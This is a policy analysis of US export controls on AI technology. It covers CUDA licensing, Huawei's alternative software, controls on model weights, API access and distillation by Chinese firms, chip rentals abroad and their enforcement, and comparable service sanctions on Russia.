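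Nvidia lists its products' export classifications in a search tool, which NVIDIA's *Export Regulations* describes as informational only. The company has classified at least one CUDA product, for mobile phone networks, as EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the Control List. Most Chinese companies can receive EAR99 software without a license, but most companies on the Entity List need one. If the main toolkit is published, though, even those companies can receive it without a license.

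BIS could avoid that problem by adding CUDA to the Control List and telling Nvidia to stop the free downloads. Nvidia would then no longer publish new versions. But programs on chips already in China would keep running, because CUDA needs no key and works without an internet connection. The license lets Nvidia end the agreement if it stops providing the toolkit in a country, and users must then destroy their copies, but Nvidia has no technical means of making them do so.

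As with firmware, a cutoff would take effect gradually. The chips' owners would not get faster libraries, and new versions of PyTorch would eventually require a version of CUDA that the controls barred them from having. The effect would be greater on chips that reached China later. Nvidia added support for its Blackwell generation in a CUDA version released in January 2025, so smuggled Blackwell chips would not work properly with an older toolkit. A later generation would need a toolkit that nobody in China has yet.

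The smuggler could probably get the new toolkit anyway, because Nvidia would still have to supply it to many customers elsewhere, and one of them could copy it to a Chinese website. PyTorch's standard installation also includes Nvidia libraries, which Chinese universities copy to their own servers for faster downloads. To restrict access, Nvidia would have to check every user's identity and persuade the PyTorch project to do the same, which would annoy the programmers whose loyalty makes CUDA valuable. The restriction would mostly affect large Chinese firms that obey American law because they have business abroad, and would have little effect on military laboratories.

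Nvidia's license also restricts translation layers, which let programs written for CUDA run on other companies' chips. Users may not take apart the output of Nvidia's tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that the clause appeared in the documents installed with CUDA 11.6, and suggests it was aimed at the translation program ZLUDA and some Chinese chipmakers.

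The clause covers compiled programs, not the source code that programmers write. A Chinese chipmaker can therefore build its own compiler for code written in CUDA's style. Moore Threads, one such company, said in March 2024 that its conversion tool was unaffected. Another clause licenses CUDA only for developing programs for systems with Nvidia chips, but a company that never uses Nvidia's toolkit has not agreed to either restriction. Nvidia could sue a company that had agreed to them, but it would struggle to enforce an American judgment if the company's assets were all in China.

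### The cost of moving to Huawei's software

Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, which includes a compiler, libraries and tools for Ascend chips. In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source, partly so that customers could correct and extend it. The US government would also be unable to restrict the published parts.

Moving an ordinary PyTorch program to an Ascend chip may take only a few changes if CANN already has a fast version of every operation the program uses. If one is missing, an engineer has to write it. This is difficult on older Ascend chips because programmers must manage much of the data movement inside the chip, whereas Nvidia chips handle more of it automatically. Huawei designed its newer Ascend 950 to also support CUDA's style of programming with many threads, which should make existing kernels easier to adapt.

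Running a model on Huawei's Ascend chips appears to be much easier than training one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips but had persistent technical problems, even with Huawei engineers at its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend to run the model. A failed training run can waste months of work on thousands of chips, while a company can move a finished model one server at a time and compare its answers with those from the old machines.

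Training on Ascend is possible, however. Huawei researchers reported in May 2025 that they had trained a language model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, using 30 percent of the chips' theoretical peak performance. That is respectable for so large a run, but the researchers had direct access to the chips' designers. In January 2026 Zhipu announced an image model trained entirely on Ascend.

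Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) that DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA for training. DeepSeek's plan will be a much better test of the Ascend platform than Huawei's own work, since DeepSeek has to compete with companies that use Nvidia chips.

AI is probably making switching easier. Coding agents can translate a kernel, compare its results with the original's and try again until they match. They can measure its speed in the same way. This helps Huawei, because rewriting thousands of kernels used to require engineers who understood both kinds of chip. As with chip design software, a cutoff would give Chinese companies a stronger reason to switch.

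BIS has tried to make the Chinese alternative less attractive. In May 2025 it warned that using chips such as Huawei's Ascend "risks violating" the EAR, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning rests on the same prohibition that keeps Nvidia from servicing smuggled chips. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* explains that the prohibition covers even using or storing an illegally exported item. A bank in Malaysia might therefore avoid Ascend chips for fear of American penalties, but a Chinese company with no American business has much less to fear.

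### The control on model weights

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the Control List under the code (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting later training such as fine-tuning. BIS believed that no existing model met this threshold, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released that July, took five times the threshold.

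Sending covered weights to any foreign country would have required a license. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* listed the United States and 17 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could use an exception if they stored the weights securely. Companies based elsewhere would have faced a presumption of denial. A Swiss bank, for example, would probably not have received a license to keep a copy of a leading American model in Zurich, but an American cloud company could have kept one there in a secure data center and served the bank from it.

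BIS excluded three kinds of model:

| Excluded model | Reason or effect |
|---|---|
| Any model with published weights | Follows the EAR's general exclusion for published technology |
| A closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest open one | Avoids controlling a model when a larger one is free to download |
| A closed model built on published weights, with up to 10^25 further operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever is higher | Lets companies adapt open models without a license |

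The second exclusion would have let foreign developers loosen an American control. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed American model trained with fewer would have become free to export. That would have been reasonable if the models were equally capable, but the number of operations doesn't measure capability very well. An American model trained more efficiently might have lost its protection despite being far better than the Chinese one.

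The control also applied to weights produced abroad with American chips. If a Chinese company had rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would have needed a license to download the weights to Shanghai, because a special foreign direct product rule made them subject to the EAR. BIS would have been controlling the weights rather than the rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) exempted intentional publication, so the company could have avoided the license requirement by making the weights public, as many leading Chinese developers already do.

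The security requirements may have been the most useful part for companies with closed models, because a developer that makes money from secret weights already has a strong reason not to give them away. Approved data centers had to store covered weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through every connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the data center had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so extracting it in six months requires only about 127 kilobytes per second, far less than an ordinary home internet connection can carry.

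BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so these requirements were never tested in practice. The rule's rescission in November 2026 removed both 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights, as Holland & Knight reported. Unpublished weights probably remain subject to the EAR as ordinary technology, so a developer would still need a license to send them to most companies on the Entity List. But the developer can now generally send them to an unlisted Chinese company without a license, unless it knows of a prohibited use.

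Removing the control on model weights has done the United States little harm so far, because the main American developers don't sell their best weights to Chinese companies. The removal matters more for smaller developers that license closed models to customers, and for a developer in financial trouble that might sell its weights to raise money. Neither the old control nor its removal affects theft, because the control relied on exporters applying for licenses.

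According to Singh, some American policymakers have also discussed limiting Chinese open models entering the United States, on security grounds, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. A source at a Chinese lab thought Congress might make it illegal to download and deploy such models. Such a law could stop an American bank from using Kimi, because regulators can inspect the bank, but it would do much less to stop an individual with a copy at home.

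### Access through an API

A developer that keeps its model weights on its own servers can sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer sees every request and can refuse further ones, so it has more control over restricted users than any supplier of software or weights.

American developers have used this control even though they have no general legal duty to exclude Chinese businesses. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024, although Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through its own cloud. GitHub classifies its AI programming assistant, Copilot, as mass-market software that can go to most countries without a license. It bars Copilot from Iran, North Korea, Russia and a few other places, but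 not from China.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies controlled by owners in regions where it doesn't offer Claude, wherever the companies operate. These include any company more than 50 percent owned by companies headquartered in those regions. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer use Claude legitimately through its subsidiary in Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

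These bans work well against a large company that signs a contract in its own name, but less well against customers who use a virtual private network to hide their location, pay with a foreign card, or buy access from a reseller. A Chinese developer may go to that trouble for distillation, a technique in which it sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

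In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account low enough to stop this would also have blocked many honest customers. Anthropic had to look for signs that the accounts were coordinated, such as shared payment methods and similar questions at similar times.

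On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. American companies do routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but this defense doesn't address Anthropic's further complaints about false identities and broken contracts.

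The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), they would total 32 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 450 times as many. So distilled answers can't replace most of a model's training, but they can be very valuable at the end of it, when a developer needs fewer but excellent examples of reasoning, programming or using tools.

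Developers can make their answers less useful for distillation by showing a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. They can also slow down suspicious accounts or stop serving them. But honest customers use the reasoning to check answers, and no developer can recover the answers it has already sold. A distiller can also move to whichever American company has the weakest checks, or to an open model that needs no account.

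Checking customers' identities before they get access would make fraudulent accounts more expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI voluntarily began asking organizations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some advanced models through its API. The Commerce Department's 2024 know-your-customer proposal for cloud companies would not have required this, because it covered services on which customers run software they choose. Model API customers can only send requests to software the developer has chosen.

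The House version of the Remote Access Security Act could authorize such a requirement, since unpublished weights are probably subject to the EAR. The narrower Senate version probably could not, because weights no longer have their own entry on the Control List.

The November 2026 rule may already restrict some API access, because it also applies when a permitted customer is "providing SI models" to a restricted company. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) If selling API access counts as providing a model, an American developer that used more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia to serve Chinese companies would need a license. It could avoid the requirement by serving them from Virginia. BIS should explain whether it meant to cover API access, because a developer gives up far more control when it sends a customer a model's weights.

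Requiring every user to verify their identity would be excessive, because more than a billion people use AI and most ask nothing that would help a competitor. Checking only customers who spend above a set amount on the API would exempt nearly all of them, but a distiller could divide its work among thousands of small accounts. Identity checks would be more effective if developers also shared signs of coordinated use, since a distiller that loses its accounts at Anthropic can open new ones at OpenAI the same day. Developers would need rules on what they may share, because customers' questions can contain medical records or trade secrets.

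## How Chinese companies rented restricted chips and what enforcement changed

Before November 2026, many Chinese companies rented Nvidia's newest chips from cloud providers in other countries. These providers don't publish customer lists, so most public information comes from journalists' accounts of individual deals.

### The deals that became public

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, was training AI systems for finance and science on about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, argued that this was enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one. That probably understates the cluster's capacity. At 36,000 TPP per chip, it came to about 83 million TPP, seven times the limit BIS later set. Running at 40 percent of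 its peak speed for 90 days, it could have performed 1.6 × 10^25 operations, about five times what DeepSeek needed to train V3 but 3 percent of the estimate for Grok 4.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns WeChat, made a much larger deal a month later. Tan reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud provider, which the data center contractor Introl identified as Datasection. Those chips total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the limit. Tencent also reportedly had a five-year lease on 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk reports that after US officials expressed concern, Oracle cancelled the lease in early November 2026, before BIS issued its rule.

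80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes a smaller case from 2025. Four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model in Malaysia and fly home with it. An operator monitoring its network for large file transfers to or from China would not have detected the data arriving or the model leaving.

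The most controversial provider is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk put its reported purchases of Nvidia chips at $7.5 billion or more.

### What was legal and what may not have been

Most companies then understood the rules to allow these rentals. Tan called such arrangements "perfectly legal" in May 2026. In August, BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

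Under BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule, some of the sales behind these rentals may have been illegal if the supplier knew that a restricted company would use more than half of a site. It is not publicly known how much of the Indonesian site INF Tech used or how much of the Japanese site Tencent used.

Nvidia seems to have applied a similar test before BIS announced its own. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* summarizes a CNBC report that Nvidia had refused to supply cloud companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese customers. It is unclear when or why Nvidia adopted this policy. If the 2023 rule prompted it, other companies would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen BIS's interpretation.

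US authorities mainly suspect Megaspeed of sending chips to China, which is illegal without a license under any reading of the rules. Singapore has investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, Investing News Network (2026) reported, and Malaysia's prime minister said on November 13 that there was no indication the chips had left his country.

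Lawful renting can hide smuggling. A company that rents chips to large Chinese customers has a good reason to buy thousands of them, so its orders alone don't look suspicious. Detecting smuggling therefore requires checking whether the chips are still on site.

### How much computing power China rented

Analysts usually convert different chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their peak speeds. The published estimates use several methods:

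| Estimate | Rented H100 equivalents | Share of China's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, April 2026 | 1.03 million (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) | 37 percent |
| King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | Not estimated as a share |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027 | About a quarter by the end of 2026, a third by the end of 2027 |
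| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million in clusters suited to training leading models | A fifth of the total, a third of such clusters |

For the April estimate, ChinaTalk's analyst assigned a range of possible sizes to each known or reported project and added a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The analyst then ran a simulation that repeatedly picked values from these ranges and added them up. The largest uncertainty came from a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say.

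King's lower figure adds up rentals that journalists had reported. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't offer cloud services, and chips set aside for leading American AI developers. That left about 9 million available to rent. Chinese companies cannot plausibly have rented all of them, and King thought the true figure was probably close to 670,000 if the press reports were accurate. But a total based on reported deals will be too low if many deals went unreported.

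The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated China's AI computing power by counting Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The institute forecast that remote access could provide a quarter of that power by the end of 2026, according to Singh, who cited Nikkei Asia. The Russian technology site ServerNews reported that the institute put China's total at 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million by the end of 2027.

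The estimates agree more closely on the amount than on the share of China's total. Three of the four are roughly a million H100 equivalents, and King's preferred figure is not far below. The shares vary more because estimates of China's total range from 2.8 million to more than 4.6 million. Analysts rely on many of the same news stories and on data from Epoch AI, so their agreement on the amount is weaker evidence than it looks.

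ChinaTalk found that three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. BIS could therefore learn a great deal by examining these four sites, but it would miss small rentals scattered among many providers.

ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to records that a House committee released on November 19. BIS returned all of the applications without a decision. ChinaTalk calculated that if BIS had approved them, the chips would have added about as much computing power as Chinese companies were already renting.

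### The first weeks under the new rule

On November 26, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro passed this on to their customers, according to CNA's version of the article, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Investing News Network reported that a source called the halt a stopgap until the government explained how to get licenses, and that American-owned operators appeared to be exempt.

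The halt may still affect American AI companies. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) named Firmus, an Nvidia-backed cloud company that plans two data centers in Malaysia for OpenAI and has agreed to rent chips in the region to Meta. BIS's exemption for American buyers depends on who owns the buyer, so a foreign cloud company needs a license even if all its customers are American.

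Sellers have also become much stricter about cloud companies' customers and, according to Leon, now refuse to supply providers that rent any computing power to Chinese companies. Sellers had to look for new buyers for thousands of B300s meant for data centers with Chinese customers, and Asian cloud companies began offering their servers to American customers. B300 rental prices fell about 7 percent in a month.

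The 7 percent fall in prices is modest, which suggests that other customers are willing to use most of these chips. But some of the fall may have come before the rule, and existing providers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If many of them drop their Chinese customers shortly before then, prices could fall further.

An executive at a cloud provider complained to the Financial Times that the deadline was approaching but nobody could tell companies how to get a license. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), BIS issued guidance on December 1, and some operators must get permission by the deadline to keep serving restricted companies. If the guidance does require this, it goes further than the rule, in which BIS only warns such operators of future export restrictions.

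Early coverage of the rule does not mention any licenses being granted under § 744.24. BIS keeps applications confidential, so it could have granted licenses without the public knowing.

### Why sellers went further than the law

Nvidia's halt is largely what the law requires. In those four countries, a supplier without a license has to hold any order that doesn't qualify for the American exemption, even if the data center serves only local banks.

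The refusal to supply anyone with a Chinese customer goes beyond what the law requires. Suppose a data center in Japan has 5,000 B300s and rents 100 of them to a Chinese retailer. The retailer uses 5.4 million TPP and 2 percent of the site, well below both of BIS's limits, so a supplier could legally send the data center more chips without a license.

However, the supplier has little reason to take the risk. Suppose it would earn $4 million on a $50 million order. If the sale turns out to be illegal, the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $100 million, so a 4 percent chance of the maximum penalty would cancel the expected profit. The supplier also gives up much less than $4 million by refusing, because AI chips are scarce and it can sell the same servers to someone else. Refusing also saves it the cost of investigating the data center's customers.

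This makes the rule more effective than its wording alone would make it. A Chinese company that planned to split its rentals among several providers to stay below 12 million TPP at each may now find that none will serve it. But the same caution also shuts out a Chinese retailer whose rental BIS chose not to restrict. That caution could also end quickly, since Nvidia can relax its policy whenever it decides the risk has fallen.

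### Reactions in Asia

Hours after BIS announced the rule, Singapore's government said it was studying the details and talking to affected companies, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Beijing condemned the restrictions and said it would take "the necessary steps to safeguard its legitimate interests." Leah Fahy, an economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, thought those steps might include tighter export controls on critical minerals, which China has used before to win concessions from Washington.

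Malaysia has more at stake, with 55 data centers in operation and 117 approved projects in all. Its trade ministry said the country would not allow itself to be used to get around export controls. The ministry also denied clearing Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and said routine site visits did not amount to clearance. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* reported that analysts expected the industry to rely more on American cloud companies, which already give local builders much of their work.

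Executives in China have begun to warn of delays. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu are more exposed, because they are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors.

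VOA reported that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, was already behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could push it into 2027. The rule can't fully explain that delay, because a model due in November should have finished most of its training before the rule took effect. American developers' measures against distillation may also have slowed Zhipu.

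In ChinaTalk's rough model from November, every additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's most advanced computing power by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. The effect depends mainly on enforcement and on how broadly BIS interprets the exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes that company is ByteDance. The rule might not cover much of ByteDance's computing power if BIS accepted that it was used only to recommend videos.

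### How BIS can enforce the rule

BIS has few people to check any of this. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer who visited one Malaysian data center a week would need more than a year to see the 55 now in operation. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that checking hardware exports already strained BIS's resources.

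A visit also reveals less about a rental than about a shipment. An inspector can count servers and compare their serial numbers with sales records, but the servers look the same whether the customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. To find out who is using them, the inspector needs contracts, payment records and customer files, which BIS usually cannot seize abroad without the host government's help.

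Host governments can make a large difference to enforcement when they act. In July 2025 the Trump administration was drafting restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Malaysia then began requiring permits to export advanced American chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, 80,000 Hours reported. The size of the fall suggests the permits mattered, though other factors may have contributed and some smugglers probably switched routes.

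Export permits don't restrict remote access, because the chips stay in Malaysia. Malaysia's government is drafting a law that would make data centers disclose their operators, locations, electricity consumption and number of imported AI chips, which would help reveal missing chips. But as The Business Times described it, the law would not require them to disclose their customers, which is the information BIS needs most.

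Official records may also be unreliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The Megaspeed case shows how long enforcement can take even when officials know whom to investigate. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed its former executive, and the Justice Department took over the case late that year. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List until late November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as November 23, while Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts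 AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* gives it as November 25.

A shortage of inspectors doesn't explain the whole delay. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

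The listing came too late to stop Megaspeed from buying most of its chips. Other suppliers now also need a license to sell to it, but the chips it already has can keep running.

Losing access to future chips is usually a more serious threat to a foreign data center than a fine. BIS can impose large penalties on a company with American assets, as with Cadence's $140.6 million settlement, but it may struggle to collect from a company with none. Almost every cloud company needs new chips to stay competitive, and the risk of losing them also worries its lenders. Bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project in which Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, was to lease computing power to ByteDance. CNA reported that ByteDance might drop the deal.

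The threat is weaker against an operator that earns most of its money from Chinese tenants. Tan notes that many of these tenants have reserved computing power in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. If such a tenant provides 70 percent of an operator's revenue, the operator may lose more by dropping the tenant than by going without new American chips for a few years. It could also buy Chinese chips once Chinese manufacturers have enough to export. BIS would then have to threaten the operator's lenders and suppliers as well, or persuade the host government to act.

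All these measures depend on Washington's willingness to use them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes two scenarios, strict enforcement and a bargain with China, and puts the likely outcome between them. In 2025, the administration withdrew its restrictions on chip design software within six weeks of imposing them, as part of a trade truce. That precedent gives operators a reason to keep their Chinese customers until shortly before the February deadline, in case the new rule is also withdrawn as part of a bargain.

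## What sanctions on cloud and software services did in Russia and Iran

BIS's control on remote access is weeks old, so there is little evidence yet of how its targets will adapt. Bans on services to Russia and Iran have a longer record. Western governments have restricted IT services to Russian companies since 2022, and the United States has had a near-total trade embargo on Iran since 1995.

### What the bans on Russia cover

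OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) sets out the main American ban, which took effect on September 12, 2024. It prohibits supplying two groups of services to anyone in Russia. The first is IT consultancy and design, such as advising a company on what hardware to buy or writing a program for it. The second is technical support and cloud delivery for software used to manage a business or to design and manufacture products.

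Under OFAC's guidance (2024), for example, an American company may not sell a Russian firm an online subscription to business planning software or send it a patch for a computer-aided design program. It may sell the firm online software for health records, because that is not on the list of restricted software. Free web applications such as email and spreadsheets are still allowed, and so is internet access.

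OFAC restricts cloud services only when they deliver the listed kinds of software. The ban therefore appears not to cover the rental of bare AI servers, unless the provider also advises the customer on using them. Providers still can't do business with Russian companies that OFAC has blocked.

The ban excludes services to companies in Russia that Americans own or control, services needed to close or sell a business there, and services for software that the Commerce Department allows into Russia. According to OFAC's *What is covered by the exclusions under 3(i) and 3(ii)* (2024), the last exclusion covers some civilian subsidiaries and joint ventures of companies based in the United States and allied countries. But the law firm Troutman Pepper noted that an American company may not provide the banned services to its own direct employees in Russia.

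The EU has gone further in several steps. European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026) explains the bans, which cover the Russian government and companies established in Russia:

| Service or software | In force for new contracts |
|---|---|
| IT consultancy, including custom software | October 2022 |
| Software for managing businesses and for industrial design and manufacturing | December 2023 |
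| Certain banking and financial software | July 2025 |
| AI models and platforms for training, adapting or running them | November 25, 2025 |
| High-performance and quantum computing | November 25, 2025 |

The software ban applies to online delivery as well as downloads. The EU's list, as reproduced by Better Regulation, includes programs for accounting, logistics and human resources, so the ban affects much ordinary office work.

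The EU's two bans from November 2025 are the closest parallel to controls on AI computing. A European company may not let a Russian company use a language model through an API, rent it a server with AI chips, or sell it time on a supercomputer. The EU set no minimum, so renting a Russian company one chip for an hour is illegal, whereas § 744.24 starts at about 758 H100s.

The EU bans do not cover services to individuals in Russia, so an engineer in Moscow can legally use a French chatbot at home, but her employer can't legally buy her an account for work. If she uses her private account for the employer's code, the provider is unlikely to notice.

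National authorities can also permit banned services for purposes such as humanitarian aid, and for Russian subsidiaries of companies from the EU and partner countries. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014 concerning restrictive measures* (2025) extends this power to AI and computing services that Russians need to contribute to international open-source projects.

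The EU's 20th sanctions package, in April 2026, extended the service bans to managed cybersecurity, according to DLA Piper's *20th package of EU sanctions against Russia*. The 21st, in July, contained no new ban on software, cloud or AI services, judging by the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 21st package of sanctions against Russia*. In late November the Commission proposed a 22nd package, with measures on banks, energy, shipping, visas and sport, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports*.

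The EU and OFAC treat foreign subsidiaries more leniently than BIS does. Suppose a Russian retailer's subsidiary in Dubai wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a provider in Finland. EU law allows this if the computing power benefits only the subsidiary. OFAC uses much the same test for the software services it bans. But under the November 2026 rule, the subsidiary is a restricted company because its ultimate parent is in Russia. Anyone who knowingly sent the provider advanced chips for that rental would need a license.

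The European test is fairer to a subsidiary with a real business of its own but much harder to check. The Finnish provider can find the parent in a company register, but it cannot tell who benefits without knowing what the subsidiary does with its results.

### What Russian companies lost

Most large providers restricted their services in Russia before any law required it. In March 2022, Microsoft suspended new sales there, and Amazon and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers. Existing customers could mostly keep using the services. Amazon said it had no data centers in Russia and that its largest customers there were foreign companies with development teams in the country, so its decision hurt Russian industry less than the headlines suggested.

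SAP, the German company whose software many large firms use for accounting and supply chains, announced in April 2022 that it would leave Russia. It let Russian cloud customers choose to have their data deleted, returned to them, or moved to a data center abroad until their contracts expired. It also planned to end support for programs that customers ran on their own servers, but it couldn't take those programs back.

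The EU's software ban led to further cutoffs. In March 2024, the Russian distributor Softline told customers that Microsoft would close more than 50 cloud products to Russian organizations, including its data analysis tool Power BI. Microsoft first set the cutoff for March 20, the EU's deadline for ending existing contracts, then extended it to the end of the month. Notion, an American company that sells note-taking and project management software, closed its Russian customers' workspaces on September 9, 2024, three days before OFAC's ban took effect.

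These decisions show that a provider can end access to a hosted program very quickly, but not that customers could no longer do the work. A factory that loses an online planning tool may go back to an older program, use a pirated copy, or buy a Russian product. The switch can still harm the factory without stopping production, since it may spend months moving its records and end up with a worse tool.

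Piracy was common in Russia long before the war. BSA, an association of software makers, estimated that 62 percent of the software installed on Russian computers in 2017 was unlicensed. BSA has an interest in a high figure, but the estimate suggests that many users had no legal access to lose. In mid-2022, the newspaper Kommersant reported that Russian searches for pirated Microsoft software had risen by 80 to 250 percent since Microsoft suspended sales. These searches are weak evidence that people installed the software, and weaker evidence that companies came to depend on it.

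Russian companies can also buy licenses through firms in neighboring countries. No reliable count of these purchases exists, because both buyer and seller want to hide them. This works best for software that runs without connecting to the vendor's servers. It is riskier for a hosted service, because the provider can see that a customer registered in Kazakhstan always logs in from Moscow.

Sales of Russian substitutes have grown quickly. Astra, which makes a Russian version of Linux, reported revenue of 17.2 billion rubles in 2024, up from 5.4 billion in 2022. The research firm iKS-Consulting estimated that the Russian market for cloud infrastructure grew by about a third in 2023, to 121 billion rubles (roughly $1.4 billion).

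Sanctions explain only part of this growth. In March 2022, President Putin ordered state bodies and certain state-linked buyers to stop using foreign software in critical infrastructure from 2025, so some customers would have had to switch even if Microsoft had stayed. The revenue figures don't show whether the new products are as good as the ones they replaced. Replacing an operating system on office computers is much easier than replacing software that engineers have used for ten years to design an aircraft.

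National statistics don't show how much capability Russia lost. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia* puts Russian economic growth at 4.9 percent in 2024, the year of the main software cutoffs, and 1 percent in 2025. The Commission attributes the slowdown largely to the fading effect of military spending. High interest rates and restrictions on banks and oil also affected the economy, so the software bans could have contributed negligibly or significantly.

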